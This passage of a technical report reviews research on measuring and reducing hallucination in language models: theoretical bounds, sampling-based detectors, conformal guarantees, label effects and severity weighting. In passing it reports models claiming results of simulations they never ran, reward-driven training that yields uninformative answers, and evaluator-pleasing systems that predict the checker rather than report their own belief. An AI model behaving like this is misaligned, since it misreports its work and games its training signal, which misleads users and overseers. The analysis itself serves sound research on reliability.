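The reply succeeds against the diagonal argument, which can't explain why a chatbot invents a birthday. It doesn't refute the bounds based on missing facts or limited memory, because it assumes enough data to cover nearly every question, which would leave few singletons, and unlimited storage, which removes the memory bound. Consistent with this, Suzuki and colleagues attribute practical hallucinations to the data or the algorithm rather than to an innate limit. But for arbitrary facts that no available text records, better data may not exist, and the realistic choices are to look the answer up or to abstain.

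| Result | Assumption | Conclusion | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction to classification (Kalai and colleagues) | The model matches its training text, so δ is small | Errors are at least about twice the misclassification rate | Give up the match, for example by abstaining more |
| Singleton rate (Kalai and colleagues) | The same, with arbitrary facts and a large corpus | Errors are at least about the share of examples that appear once | Abstain on missing facts or look them up |
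| Innovation (Das and Srivastava) | Facts are sparse, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true | Nearly all new statements are false | Repeat only the corpus, or use rules or feedback to tell which new statements are true |
| Memory per fact (*Space-Optimality*) | Random facts, far more false claims than facts, limited memory | Accepting every fact means accepting some false claims | More memory, retrieval, or accepting fewer facts |
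| Rules and facts (Xu and colleagues, 2026) | The same, with rules sharing the memory | Learning rules leaves less room to rule out false claims | The same |
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues, 2024) | The truth may be any computable function, and only its output is correct | Every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs for some truth | Restrict the possible truths, admit abstention, or measure probability instead of counting inputs |
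| Inseparability (Imamura) | The program always halts and must answer both sides of an inseparable pair | It can't do so without errors | Cover fewer questions, or keep to decidable ones |
| Negligible probability (Suzuki and colleagues) | Correct, representative and possibly enormous training data, with unlimited storage | The risk can be as close to zero as we like | Not an impossibility result, but its guarantee fails if the data fall short |

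## Estimating the risk from a model's own probabilities

The formula for the Bayes risk requires a posterior, which nobody can write down for a real chatbot. But we can observe the model's own distribution over answers by sampling many replies or, with open models, by reading off the probability of each reply. Several methods use this distribution in place of the posterior. For example, if a model names Ada in half its replies, these methods estimate that the probability she is the chair is about one half.

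These methods are attractive because they need no answer key. They work only as far as the model's distribution matches the posterior.

### Imagining further examples

*Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* applies this substitution to prompts that contain worked examples. In its news-labelling task, the labelled examples D in the prompt only narrow down the hidden mechanism f that decides which labels are admissible. The posterior hallucination rate is the chance that a sampled answer is inadmissible, averaged over the mechanisms that remain possible:

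h(x) = Σ_f P(f | D) P(y ∉ A(f, x) | x, D),

where y is the model's answer to the query x.

A language model doesn't provide P(f | D), so the paper uses a theorem by Joseph Doob. The theorem implies that, under general conditions, enough examples from a mechanism identify it. A long list of examples can therefore replace f, and the model can generate that list. The procedure has five steps.

1. Give the model the original examples and let it generate more, as if the list continued.
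2. Put the query after this extended list, sample some answers and record their probabilities. Set a cutoff so that a fraction ε of these answers are less probable than it.
3. Sample a new answer using only the original examples.
4. Calculate the new answer's probability under the extended list, and count it as a hallucination if it falls below the cutoff.
5. Repeat with many answers and many imagined lists. The share of hallucinations is the estimate.

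The estimate rises when the original examples could illustrate two different tasks, because some imagined lists follow one task while some sampled answers follow the other. It is lower when the examples make the task clear, because the lists all follow that task and the answers fit them.

The result is the risk of sampling an answer, which can be higher than the minimum risk. If each imagined list specified who chairs the committee, the estimate would approach 0.62, whereas always answering "Ada" has a risk of 0.50. We could also estimate the minimum risk from the same lists by testing every candidate answer against every list and keeping the one that fits most often. With only a few lists, this estimate would tend to be too low, because chance would partly determine which answer fit most often.

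The method assumes that the examples are independent draws from one mechanism, so their order doesn't matter. It also assumes that the model's probabilities are close to those of an ideal Bayesian:

p_model(y | x, D) ≈ Σ_f p(y | x, f) P(f | D).

The right-hand side is called the posterior predictive distribution. If the model matches it, the model already uses the prompt correctly, so the method can't detect errors that come from using the prompt badly. The paper acknowledges this limit and addresses only hallucinations caused by missing context. In one of its examples, a model that never learned calculus answers an integration question with "Dua Lipa", and more worked examples wouldn't help it.

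The first test used artificial curves, where the true hallucination rate can be calculated. The estimate fell along with the true rate as the number of examples grew, but it was usually too low, especially with many examples. The language tests used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with 2 to 32 examples in the prompt and five more in each imagined list. With ε at 0.75, so that only the most probable answers counted as admissible, the estimate followed the error rate on the sentiment, subjectivity and news topic tasks. It failed on a medical task and on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The model did little better than guessing on all three.

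In another comparison, the paper replaced the imagined examples with real ones but still used the model's own probabilities to decide which answers were hallucinations. By that standard, the estimate was accurate on all six tasks, including the three where it did not match the actual error rate. So the method predicted how the model's probabilities would change with more examples, even where those probabilities bore little relation to the correct labels.

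### Do models behave like Bayesians?

Further examples may raise or lower a Bayesian's probability for an answer, but the expected change is zero. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and the imagined lists depend on it. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found violations in three experiments and concluded that learning from examples in a prompt isn't Bayesian. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* replies that these tests are stringent and that a Bayesian approximation can still be useful.

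Later work helps show when the approximation fails. In *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one text. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Each imagined list in the Llama-2 tests contained only five new examples, so if the drift is similar there, those estimates come from before the probabilities settle.

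The model didn't become more accurate when its probabilities settled. On a test of common sense, the settled probabilities favoured the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers just asked the question. Accuracy returned to 78% when they started the list with five answers the model had given to the plain question. Kim and colleagues warn that their method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct.

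A Bayesian's predictions also shouldn't depend on the order of independent examples, but a language model's often do. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025) accepts this, but finds that the models' predictions are closer to a Bayesian's than to those of a standard non-Bayesian method that simply fits the examples. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes evidence that Bayesian behaviour is only approximate when a model generates long texts, so its method filters out imagined data that break the assumption.

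Filbry, Melo and Gal (*From Prompts to Posteriors*, October 2026) tested models on problems with a known posterior. They invented eight classes of protein and gave the models a prior probability for each class and the exact rules linking classes to experimental results. The models chose experiments, saw the results and stated their posterior. Without reasoning, their final probability for the true class was, on average, over 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian running its own experiments. With reasoning, recent models were nearly exact. In a harder version that required numerical simulation, models sometimes reported the output of simulations they hadn't run. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the correct posterior once it could run Python code.

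This is encouraging for models that reason about stated probabilities, but less so for the posterior hallucination rate, which is calculated directly from the probabilities of a model's next words, without reasoning. A request for a stranger's birthday also doesn't include the prior or the rules.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy needs no imagined examples. The user asks the same question several times, a program groups replies that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy of the groups. If c_j of N replies fall into group j, the simplest estimate is

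−Σ_j (c_j/N) log₂(c_j/N).

The table shows three possible sets of ten replies to "Who chairs the committee?"

| Replies, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | Share of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Ada, 3 Ben, 2 Cleo | 1.49 bits | 0.5 |
| 9 Ada, 1 Ben | 0.47 bits | 0.9 |
| 10 Ben | 0 bits | 1.0 |

Without the grouping, ten replies that all name Ada in different words would have an entropy of 3.32 bits instead of zero. High entropy is a warning sign, but it isn't a probability of error, so a developer still has to choose a cutoff.

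Ten replies per question is expensive, and with fewer the simple estimate is unreliable. A single reply always scores zero, which looks like complete certainty. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, correct for this by treating the shares of the different meanings as unknown. They start from a prior over possible shares, update it with the replies, and calculate the expected entropy. With K possible meanings and a prior weight of α on each, this is

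ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ_j [(α + c_j)/(Kα + N)] ψ(α + c_j + 1),

where ψ is a standard function called the digamma function. The result is in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. For three candidates and α = 1, one reply of "Ada" gives an expected entropy of 1.20 bits. After ten replies of "Ada" it is 0.68 bits. The estimate falls as the evidence of consistency builds up, instead of starting at zero.

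The full method also uses the probabilities of the replies. If the model gives the exact reply "It's Paris" a probability of 0.7, the meaning "Paris" must have a share of at least 0.7. The number of possible meanings is usually unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues estimate it from separate training questions. Their method can stop early on easy questions and draw more replies on hard ones. It needed 59% as many replies as the original method to detect hallucinations equally well.

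### Choosing the most typical answer

Minimum-Bayes-risk selection, the method that Fang and colleagues use, chooses an answer instead of raising a warning. From candidates c_1, …, c_N, it picks the ŷ with the highest average similarity U to the whole set:

(1/N) Σ_i U(c_i, ŷ).

If U is 1 for replies with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, this is a majority vote. With five replies for Ada, three for Ben and two for Cleo, it picks Ada with a score of 0.5. For long answers, Fang and colleagues typically weight similarity of meaning at 0.6 and similarity of wording at 0.4. Their system declines to answer if the best score is below a threshold.

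Despite its name, the method minimizes the true Bayes risk only if the candidates are draws from the posterior. Drawing more of them doesn't fix a biased source. Fang and colleagues calculate how many independent replies a set of correlated ones is worth. For K models with M replies each, and a correlation ρ between errors from the same model, the number is

KM / (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the 16 replies from four models are worth only 6.4 independent ones. More replies from each model could not raise that number above eight.

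### Agreement with itself

Suppose a model learned from an old web page that Ben chairs the committee, but Ada has since replaced him. The model outputs "Ben" all ten times it is asked who the chair is. The semantic entropy is zero, and minimum-Bayes-risk selection returns "Ben" with a perfect score. Both results would be the same if Ben were still the chair.

No refinement of either method can separate the two cases, because both methods depend only on the replies, which are identical. More samples would measure the model's consistency more precisely but give no information about the committee. The posterior hallucination rate has the same weakness, because if every imagined list contains the same mistake, the sampled answers will fit it.

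Self-agreement is still useful evidence. A model that gives three different birthdays for one person must be wrong at least twice, and we can see this without an answer key. But a low score shows only that an answer is stable, and some confident errors are false answers that the model gives consistently.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that part of a model's error is invisible in its own uncertainty, and that this part grows in long answers. The argument compares the model with a stronger one, which serves as a reference. For each possible next token x, let

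δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x),

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O is the stronger model's. If we draw tokens from the model, the average of δ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, and

E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var[δ].

Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk", but it measures disagreement between two models, not the probability of an inadmissible answer. The first term includes the model's own entropy, since the divergence can be written as a cross-entropy minus that entropy. From this, Chakrabarti concludes that the variance "has no model-readable component".

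That conclusion is too strong. The variance of δ includes the variance of log p_M, which anyone can calculate from the model alone. The model's probabilities don't determine the whole variance, but they don't determine the divergence either. Experiments are needed to show whether a model's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors.

Chakrabarti had open models write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to check each claim. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The follow-on claims numbered 10,900 and the first ones 2,858, so the signal was weaker where most of the errors were. A likely explanation is that once a model has written that Ben became chair in 2019, new samples from that point also treat him as chair and can describe his term quite consistently.

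In this report's terms, the model's own sentence adds nothing to its information about the committee, so the posterior shouldn't change. The model still continues as if the sentence were evidence. The method for estimating the posterior hallucination rate is designed to use this behaviour when a model continues a list of examples, but in a biography the same behaviour turns one mistake into several.

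The comparison of entropies covers only false claims. If true claims have even lower entropy, a detector with a lower cutoff could still catch many follow-on errors. Chakrabarti doesn't claim to have compared detectors. A separate experiment used a stronger model's probabilities to reduce the variance at each adjusted step while keeping the divergence fixed. This removed 35–74% of later false claims across six models, which is good evidence that the disagreement matters. However, the method uses information from the stronger model at every adjusted step, and Chakrabarti describes it as an upper limit on what such control could achieve, not a practical remedy.

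### Guarantees from labelled answers

To find out whether stable answers are true, someone has to check some of them. Conformal methods use these checked answers, called calibration data, to choose a cutoff with a guaranteed average error rate. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as an error if it contains a false claim. Another language model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and the answer's score is the product of its claim scores. The system discards answers that score below a cutoff τ and picks at random from the rest. It also includes an abstention with a small fixed weight, so there is always something left to pick.

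Suppose the abstention has a weight of 0.1 and 20 sampled answers share the remaining 0.9. If eight answers pass the cutoff and two of those contain false claims, the system gives a false answer with probability

(0.9 × 2/20) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 8/20) ≈ 0.20,

and abstains with probability 0.22. Let H_i(τ) be this error probability for calibration prompt i, adjusted upwards where necessary so that it never rises as τ rises. For n calibration prompts and a target error rate α, the method chooses the lowest τ for which

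(H_1(τ) + … + H_n(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for the new prompt, whose error probability is unknown and could be as high as 1. With 99 calibration prompts, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is therefore 1%.

The proof requires the calibration prompts and the new prompt to be exchangeable, which means shuffling them wouldn't change their joint probabilities. The new prompt is then no more likely to be hard than any of the others, so the average over the calibration prompts is a fair guide to it. Exchangeability fails if a developer calibrates on famous people and users ask about obscure ones. It can also fail if users learn where the system is weak and keep asking about those areas.

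The guarantee holds even if the claim scores are inaccurate, though poor scores make the system abstain more often. What the guarantee covers, however, depends on the labels. Emmenegger and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label the answers, giving it the relevant Wikipedia article for biographies, so strictly speaking they control the rate at which GPT-5.4 finds a false claim.

In tests with Llama-3.3-70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, the method kept error rates within the target. An older conformal method deletes doubtful claims from a finished answer, which often leaves a mathematical solution with missing steps. The new method gave complete solutions more often at strict targets. On biographies, a language model acting as judge preferred the older method's heavily edited answers when refusals were counted, and the answers the new method did give were slightly less likely to be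 entirely true.

That can happen because an abstention counts as a success. If the target is 10% and the system answers half the prompts, up to 20% of its answers may contain false claims. The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts, so a system can meet it and still always be wrong on a few topics.

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, offers a guarantee for each question separately. The system samples answers to the question one at a time, and a verifier checks each of them. After n answers, the true error rate should be within

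r_n = √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

of the observed rate. With probability 1 − δ this holds for every n at once, so the system may stop whenever it likes. If the observed rate plus r_n is no higher than the permitted rate, the system samples one more answer and gives it to the user. If the observed rate minus r_n is above the permitted rate, or the system reaches its sampling limit, it abstains.

This procedure needs no calibration prompts, but it does need a reliable verifier and many independent samples. With δ at 0.05, even if every answer is correct, it takes 17 answers to show that the error rate is at most 40%, and about 1,200 to show that it is at most 5%. Mohandas reports approving easy questions at the 40% level after an average of 9.3 samples, fewer than the 17 the formula requires, so the experiments are weak evidence for the procedure.

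If a verifier can check every sample, the system could also use it more simply, by checking the answer it is about to give and withholding it if the answer fails.

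## What a single risk figure leaves out

If we could check every answer a chatbot gives, we would know its hallucination risk exactly, which is how often its answers are inadmissible. We still wouldn't know why the inadmissible ones were wrong, how much of each was wrong or how much harm the errors did.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Liu and colleagues want a single definition for every task, with the evaluator specifying the reference world and the conflict policy. Their best argument is that this makes test designers state their implicit assumptions. If two tests give different rates, a reader can look for the assumption that differs. Kim and colleagues, in their audit of 91 hallucination papers, object that even a well-specified error rate combines failures that need different remedies.

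These positions are compatible because a template defines which answers count as errors, and researchers can then sort those errors by cause or severity. But an explicit definition solves only some of the problems with a single figure.

### How far the labels move the rate

According to *Mycelium* (2026), a review of methods for detecting hallucinations, scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if the benchmarks match in what the labels mean, the unit that gets a label (such as a claim or a whole answer), the metric and the mix of examples. Benchmarks also differ in whether their errors were made naturally by models, were provoked or were written by hand.

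The 900 answers that Valjakka and colleagues collected from three small models show how much the labels alone can affect hallucination rates. Every row of the table gives rates for those same answers.

| Source of the labels | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator, factual correctness | 38% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 38% | 47% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness to the reference | 79% | 81% | 99% |
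| Strict entailment | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) | 32% | 26% | 25% |

In the strict entailment test, a language model decides whether the short reference answer implies everything in the response. Almost no response passes, so the differences between the models nearly vanish. ROUGE-L rejects responses whose words overlap too little with the reference. It reverses the human ranking, moving Mistral from worst to best.

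The reversal needs some caution because Valjakka and colleagues chose a separate ROUGE-L cutoff for each model to get the best agreement with the human labels. Mistral's answers were longer, which reduces overlap, so its cutoff was the lowest. A single cutoff for all three models might have given another order. The human labels aren't perfect either, but a second annotator agreed with the first on 90.3% of a sample of 300 answers, so disagreement between annotators can't explain a gap of 40 or 50 percentage points.

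The average hallucination rate also depends on the mix of questions. Human labelers found hallucinations in 72.3% of the three models' answers to HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and in about 30% of their answers to each of the other two question sets. A different mix could move the average anywhere between those figures.

These results support Liu and colleagues. Mistral's rates of 51% and 99% don't conflict, because they are based on different admissible sets. But a written definition isn't enough if an automatic grader doesn't follow it, so Valjakka and colleagues recommend first checking any grader against a small set of human labels.

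### Errors with different causes

Even with perfect labels, two models can have the same error rate for different reasons. To separate these reasons, Kim and colleagues take each question a model gets wrong and ask it again with paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, none of which adds hints. If the model ever gives the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. If the model never answers correctly but expresses uncertainty at least once, they don't count the error as a hallucination.

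The table breaks down the wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B gave to short factual questions. The breakdown uses ten paraphrases of each question.

| Instructions tried | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only asked for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| One also invited "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The distinction predicts which errors are easy to fix. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions. With the first set of labels, the seven methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that use outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

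Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions. Nine tenths of one model's errors are semantic illusions, and nine tenths of the other's are confabulations. If the average detection and correction rates for the uncertainty-based methods applied to both models, the first model's error rate would fall to about 25% and the second's only to about 29%. A developer who knew only the 30% figure couldn't predict this difference.

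The test for semantic illusions is lenient because it requires only one right answer, which could be a guess. A model with a one-in-twenty chance of guessing correctly would succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 40% of the time. On the questions with semantic illusions, the median share of right answers over 30 paraphrases was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Kim and colleagues describe the confabulation rate as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, since trying more paraphrases can only lower it, but lucky guesses could make it too low.

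Kim and colleagues' treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. If the model answers the original prompt with a confident falsehood but says "I don't know" under one of the other instructions, they don't count the error as a hallucination. This seems to describe most of the 32% in the table, because nearly all of those errors were confabulations before the extra instruction was added. A user who asked the original question would still have received a confident false answer. Kim and colleagues criticize existing detectors for flagging this group more often than the errors they do count as hallucinations, but a detector should flag confident false answers.

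*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test of knowledge and adds a second distinction, based on how certain the model is, which gives four kinds of error.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Researchers asked three small open models each question six times. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it was right all six times and as not knowing it if it was never right. They set aside the questions in between, which were fewer than 6% of the total. They then asked the known questions again with harmless changes to the prompt, such as an instruction to be accurate, and the models got 3–14% of them wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic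 fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the two groups differed by using steering, which changes a model's internal activity in a direction associated with correct answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the knowledge. On one set of questions, it corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions and 5–7% of errors on supposedly unknown ones. This supports the distinction, although most errors of both kinds remained. The few corrections on supposedly unknown questions suggest that six wrong answers don't always mean the model lacks the knowledge.

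Between 9% and 43% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Simhi and colleagues report separately how many of these errors a method for reducing hallucinations catches. Methods that abstain when the model seems uncertain had good average results but did much worse on these errors, as one would expect.

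The two papers use different criteria for what a model knows. A model that answers a question correctly once in ten tries has accessible knowledge according to Kim and colleagues, but wouldn't pass Simhi and colleagues' test. Both criteria roughly separate excess risk from Bayes risk, but neither measures the split exactly.

Consistent and inconsistent errors can also do different kinds of harm. When the answer changes with the wording of the question, users may get conflicting information or choose the version they prefer. An error that persists however the question is worded spreads the same falsehood to everyone who asks. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks don't distinguish between the two.

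### Answers that contain many claims

Suppose an answer makes 20 independent claims, each of which is right with probability 0.98. The chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

An evaluator who counts claims reports a hallucination rate of 2%, while one who counts whole answers reports 33%. Both are correct.

We can't work out the share of answers that contain a false claim from the share of claims that are false unless we know how the errors are spread. If each answer makes 20 claims and 2% of all claims are false, 40% of answers contain a false claim when no answer has more than one. Only 2% do when the errors all fall in answers where every claim is false. Real errors probably fall somewhere in between, since a model that has made one false claim about a person often builds on it.

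In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used whole-answer scoring to train two small Qwen3 models. For each training answer, a program retrieved relevant web pages, and a larger model checked whether they contradicted the answer. The reward was 1 if it found no contradictions and 0 otherwise, so an answer with one contradiction got the same reward as an answer with ten. Another term in the training objective penalized the small model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

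The larger of the two models then wrote much shorter biographies.

| Average per biography | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 30.0 | 13.6 |
| Correct claims | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| False or unsupported claims | 21.2 | 5.0 |

The number of correct claims hardly changed, so most of the claims the model dropped would have been wrong. The reported hallucination rate fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. Dividing the averages in the table gives about 71% and 37%, presumably because the reported rates weight each biography equally, regardless of length. The choice of averaging method can thus change the rate by several points.

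Most of this improvement might not have shown up in a whole-answer rate. Each biography still had five bad claims on average, so nearly every biography would still fail unless the errors were concentrated in a few. Whole-answer scoring can therefore be a useful training signal even where it measures progress poorly.

Whole-answer scoring has an advantage in training because a model can't improve its score by adding true claims to an answer that contains false ones. If 4 of 20 claims are false, adding 20 obvious truths cuts the rate per claim from 20% to 10%, but the four false claims remain. Chen and colleagues compared their method with a reward based on the share of supported claims. That reward also reduced hallucinations in the biographies, to 51.7%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With whole-answer scoring, it was 53.9. In examples,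 the model trained on the claim-based reward wrote vaguer and more superficial text.

Whole-answer scoring has the opposite weakness, because the safest answer contains almost no claims. When Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty for changing the model's behaviour, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers. The hallucination risk doesn't reflect this change, since a one-sentence biography can be admissible. Reporting the average numbers of correct and false claims alongside the risk would reveal the change.

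### Honest answers and true answers

The definition a ∉ A(F, q) also leaves out whether an answer is sincere. An answerer may say "Cleo" even though its evidence favours Ada, and the answer isn't a hallucination if Cleo happens to be the chair.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one that the answerer's own model of the world makes most probable. By an AI system's "beliefs" they mean just the probabilities in that model, and they take no position on whether AI systems have minds.

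Their example is a football referee who relies on the linesmen to decide whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who repeats their call is honest but occasionally wrong. Another referee has linesmen who are always right but thinks they have taken bribes, and so rules a player offside when they correctly report that the player is onside. This referee is also honest but wrong. The first referee's errors are part of the Bayes risk, while the second's are all excess risk.

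To say when an honest answer must also be true, Friedl and colleagues define two conditions on the evidence. Let Y be the fact in question and o the evidence that the answerer observes. Y is knowable if, for every o that can occur, there is a value y with

P(Y = y | o) = 1.

Y is guessable if every such o has a single most likely value y, and

P(o and Y ≠ y) = 0.

The two conditions are equivalent, although guessability sounds weaker. If the second probability is zero, dividing it by P(o) shows that Y ≠ y also has probability zero given o, so Y = y has probability 1. Conversely, if one value has probability 1 given the evidence, it is the most likely value and no other can occur. For a question with one right answer, both conditions mean that the Bayes risk is zero.

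The identity of our committee chair is neither knowable nor guessable in this sense. Even when the document names Ada, the probability that she is the chair is only 0.89, so an honest answer can be false no matter how well the answerer reasons.

The answerer needs a sufficiently accurate model of the world as well as good evidence, as the suspicious referee shows. Friedl and colleagues prove that, when Y is guessable, the best guess of any answerer above a certain level of capability is always true. They measure capability by how close an agent comes to the best possible results when its environment changes. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that an agent that comes close enough must have a nearly correct model. The true answer has probability 1 given the evidence, so an agent whose probabilities are off by less than one half assigns that answer a probability above one half, making it the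 agent's best guess.

The theorem doesn't establish how high this level is. It also assumes that the agent's answer has no effect on the facts, and that the agent and the person asking describe the world with the same variables. Because it concerns best guesses, an answer can count as honest without mentioning any doubt.

A low measured risk doesn't show that a system is honest, even when the evaluator makes no mistakes on the test. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer checks an AI system's judgments about whether code is correct. One system might report its own best guess, while another predicts what the engineer will think. If the engineer is always right during the test, both can have a measured risk of zero. They differ only on code with bugs that the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove that rewarding agreement with such an evaluator can produce either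 system, unless something else in training favours honesty.

### Errors that do unequal harm

A wrong publication date and an invented court ruling each count as one hallucination. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tried to measure the difference by asking 21 open-weight models 10,000 questions. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for fabricated, in half-point steps.

Wang summarizes the severe errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. If N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, then

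log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm,

where a depends on the total number of errors and b on how quickly they become rarer as severity rises. A small b means that a larger share of the errors is severe. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong on 58.6% of questions, but their values of b were 0.655 and 1.122. For each extra point of severity, the fitted number of errors falls by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and about 13 for Ministral.

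The finding that equally accurate models can differ in severity is plausible, but the measurements are fragile. Wang reports that when people did the scoring, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different values of b. However, the human raters scored only 519 answers from 15 models, which make 105 pairs, not 210. The automatic judges' figure of 31 pairs is easier to interpret, but those judges often disagreed with each other. The ranking of models by b also changed greatly when Wang merged the nine severity levels into seven or five.

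A simple remedy from decision theory is to replace the 0-1 loss with one that gives worse errors more weight. In the next table, a minor error has a loss of 1 and a severe error a loss of w.

| Model | Minor errors | Severe errors | Hallucination rate | Average loss, w = 5 | Average loss, w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 9% | 1% | 10% | 0.14 | 1.09 |
| C | 15% | 0% | 15% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

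The weighted loss separates A from B, which have the same hallucination rate. But whether B is better than C depends on w. B is better if a severe error is less than six times as bad as a minor one, and worse if it is more. Testing can't determine how much worse a severe error is, because that is a judgment about harm.

Like squared error, weights can change which answer is best. Suppose an elevator's limit is ten people with probability 0.6 and eight with probability 0.4, and the answerer must give one number. Under 0-1 loss the best answer is ten. If overstating the limit has a loss of 20 and understating it a loss of 1, "ten" has an expected loss of 8 and "eight" an expected loss of 0.6, so "eight" is the better answer even though it is more likely to be false.

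The harm also depends on the reader. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that an error a reader notices and discounts gets the same label as one the reader acts on. Their questionnaire asks users how reliable a chatbot's answers seemed. In 386 evaluations by 193 people, the average score for factual accuracy was 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.18 for how easily users could verify sources and 0.09 for avoiding deceptive presentation. Müller and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were true, so we can't use these scores to estimate how often people believed false ones. Someone setting the weights would need to estimate that separately.

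Finally, an average loss lets many small improvements offset a severe error. With w = 100, a model could invent one more court ruling and keep the same average loss by getting 100 more dates right. A law firm might reject that trade at any plausible weight. It could instead set a maximum rate for severe errors and compare only the models that stay below it, but it would still have to choose the maximum and decide which errors count as severe.
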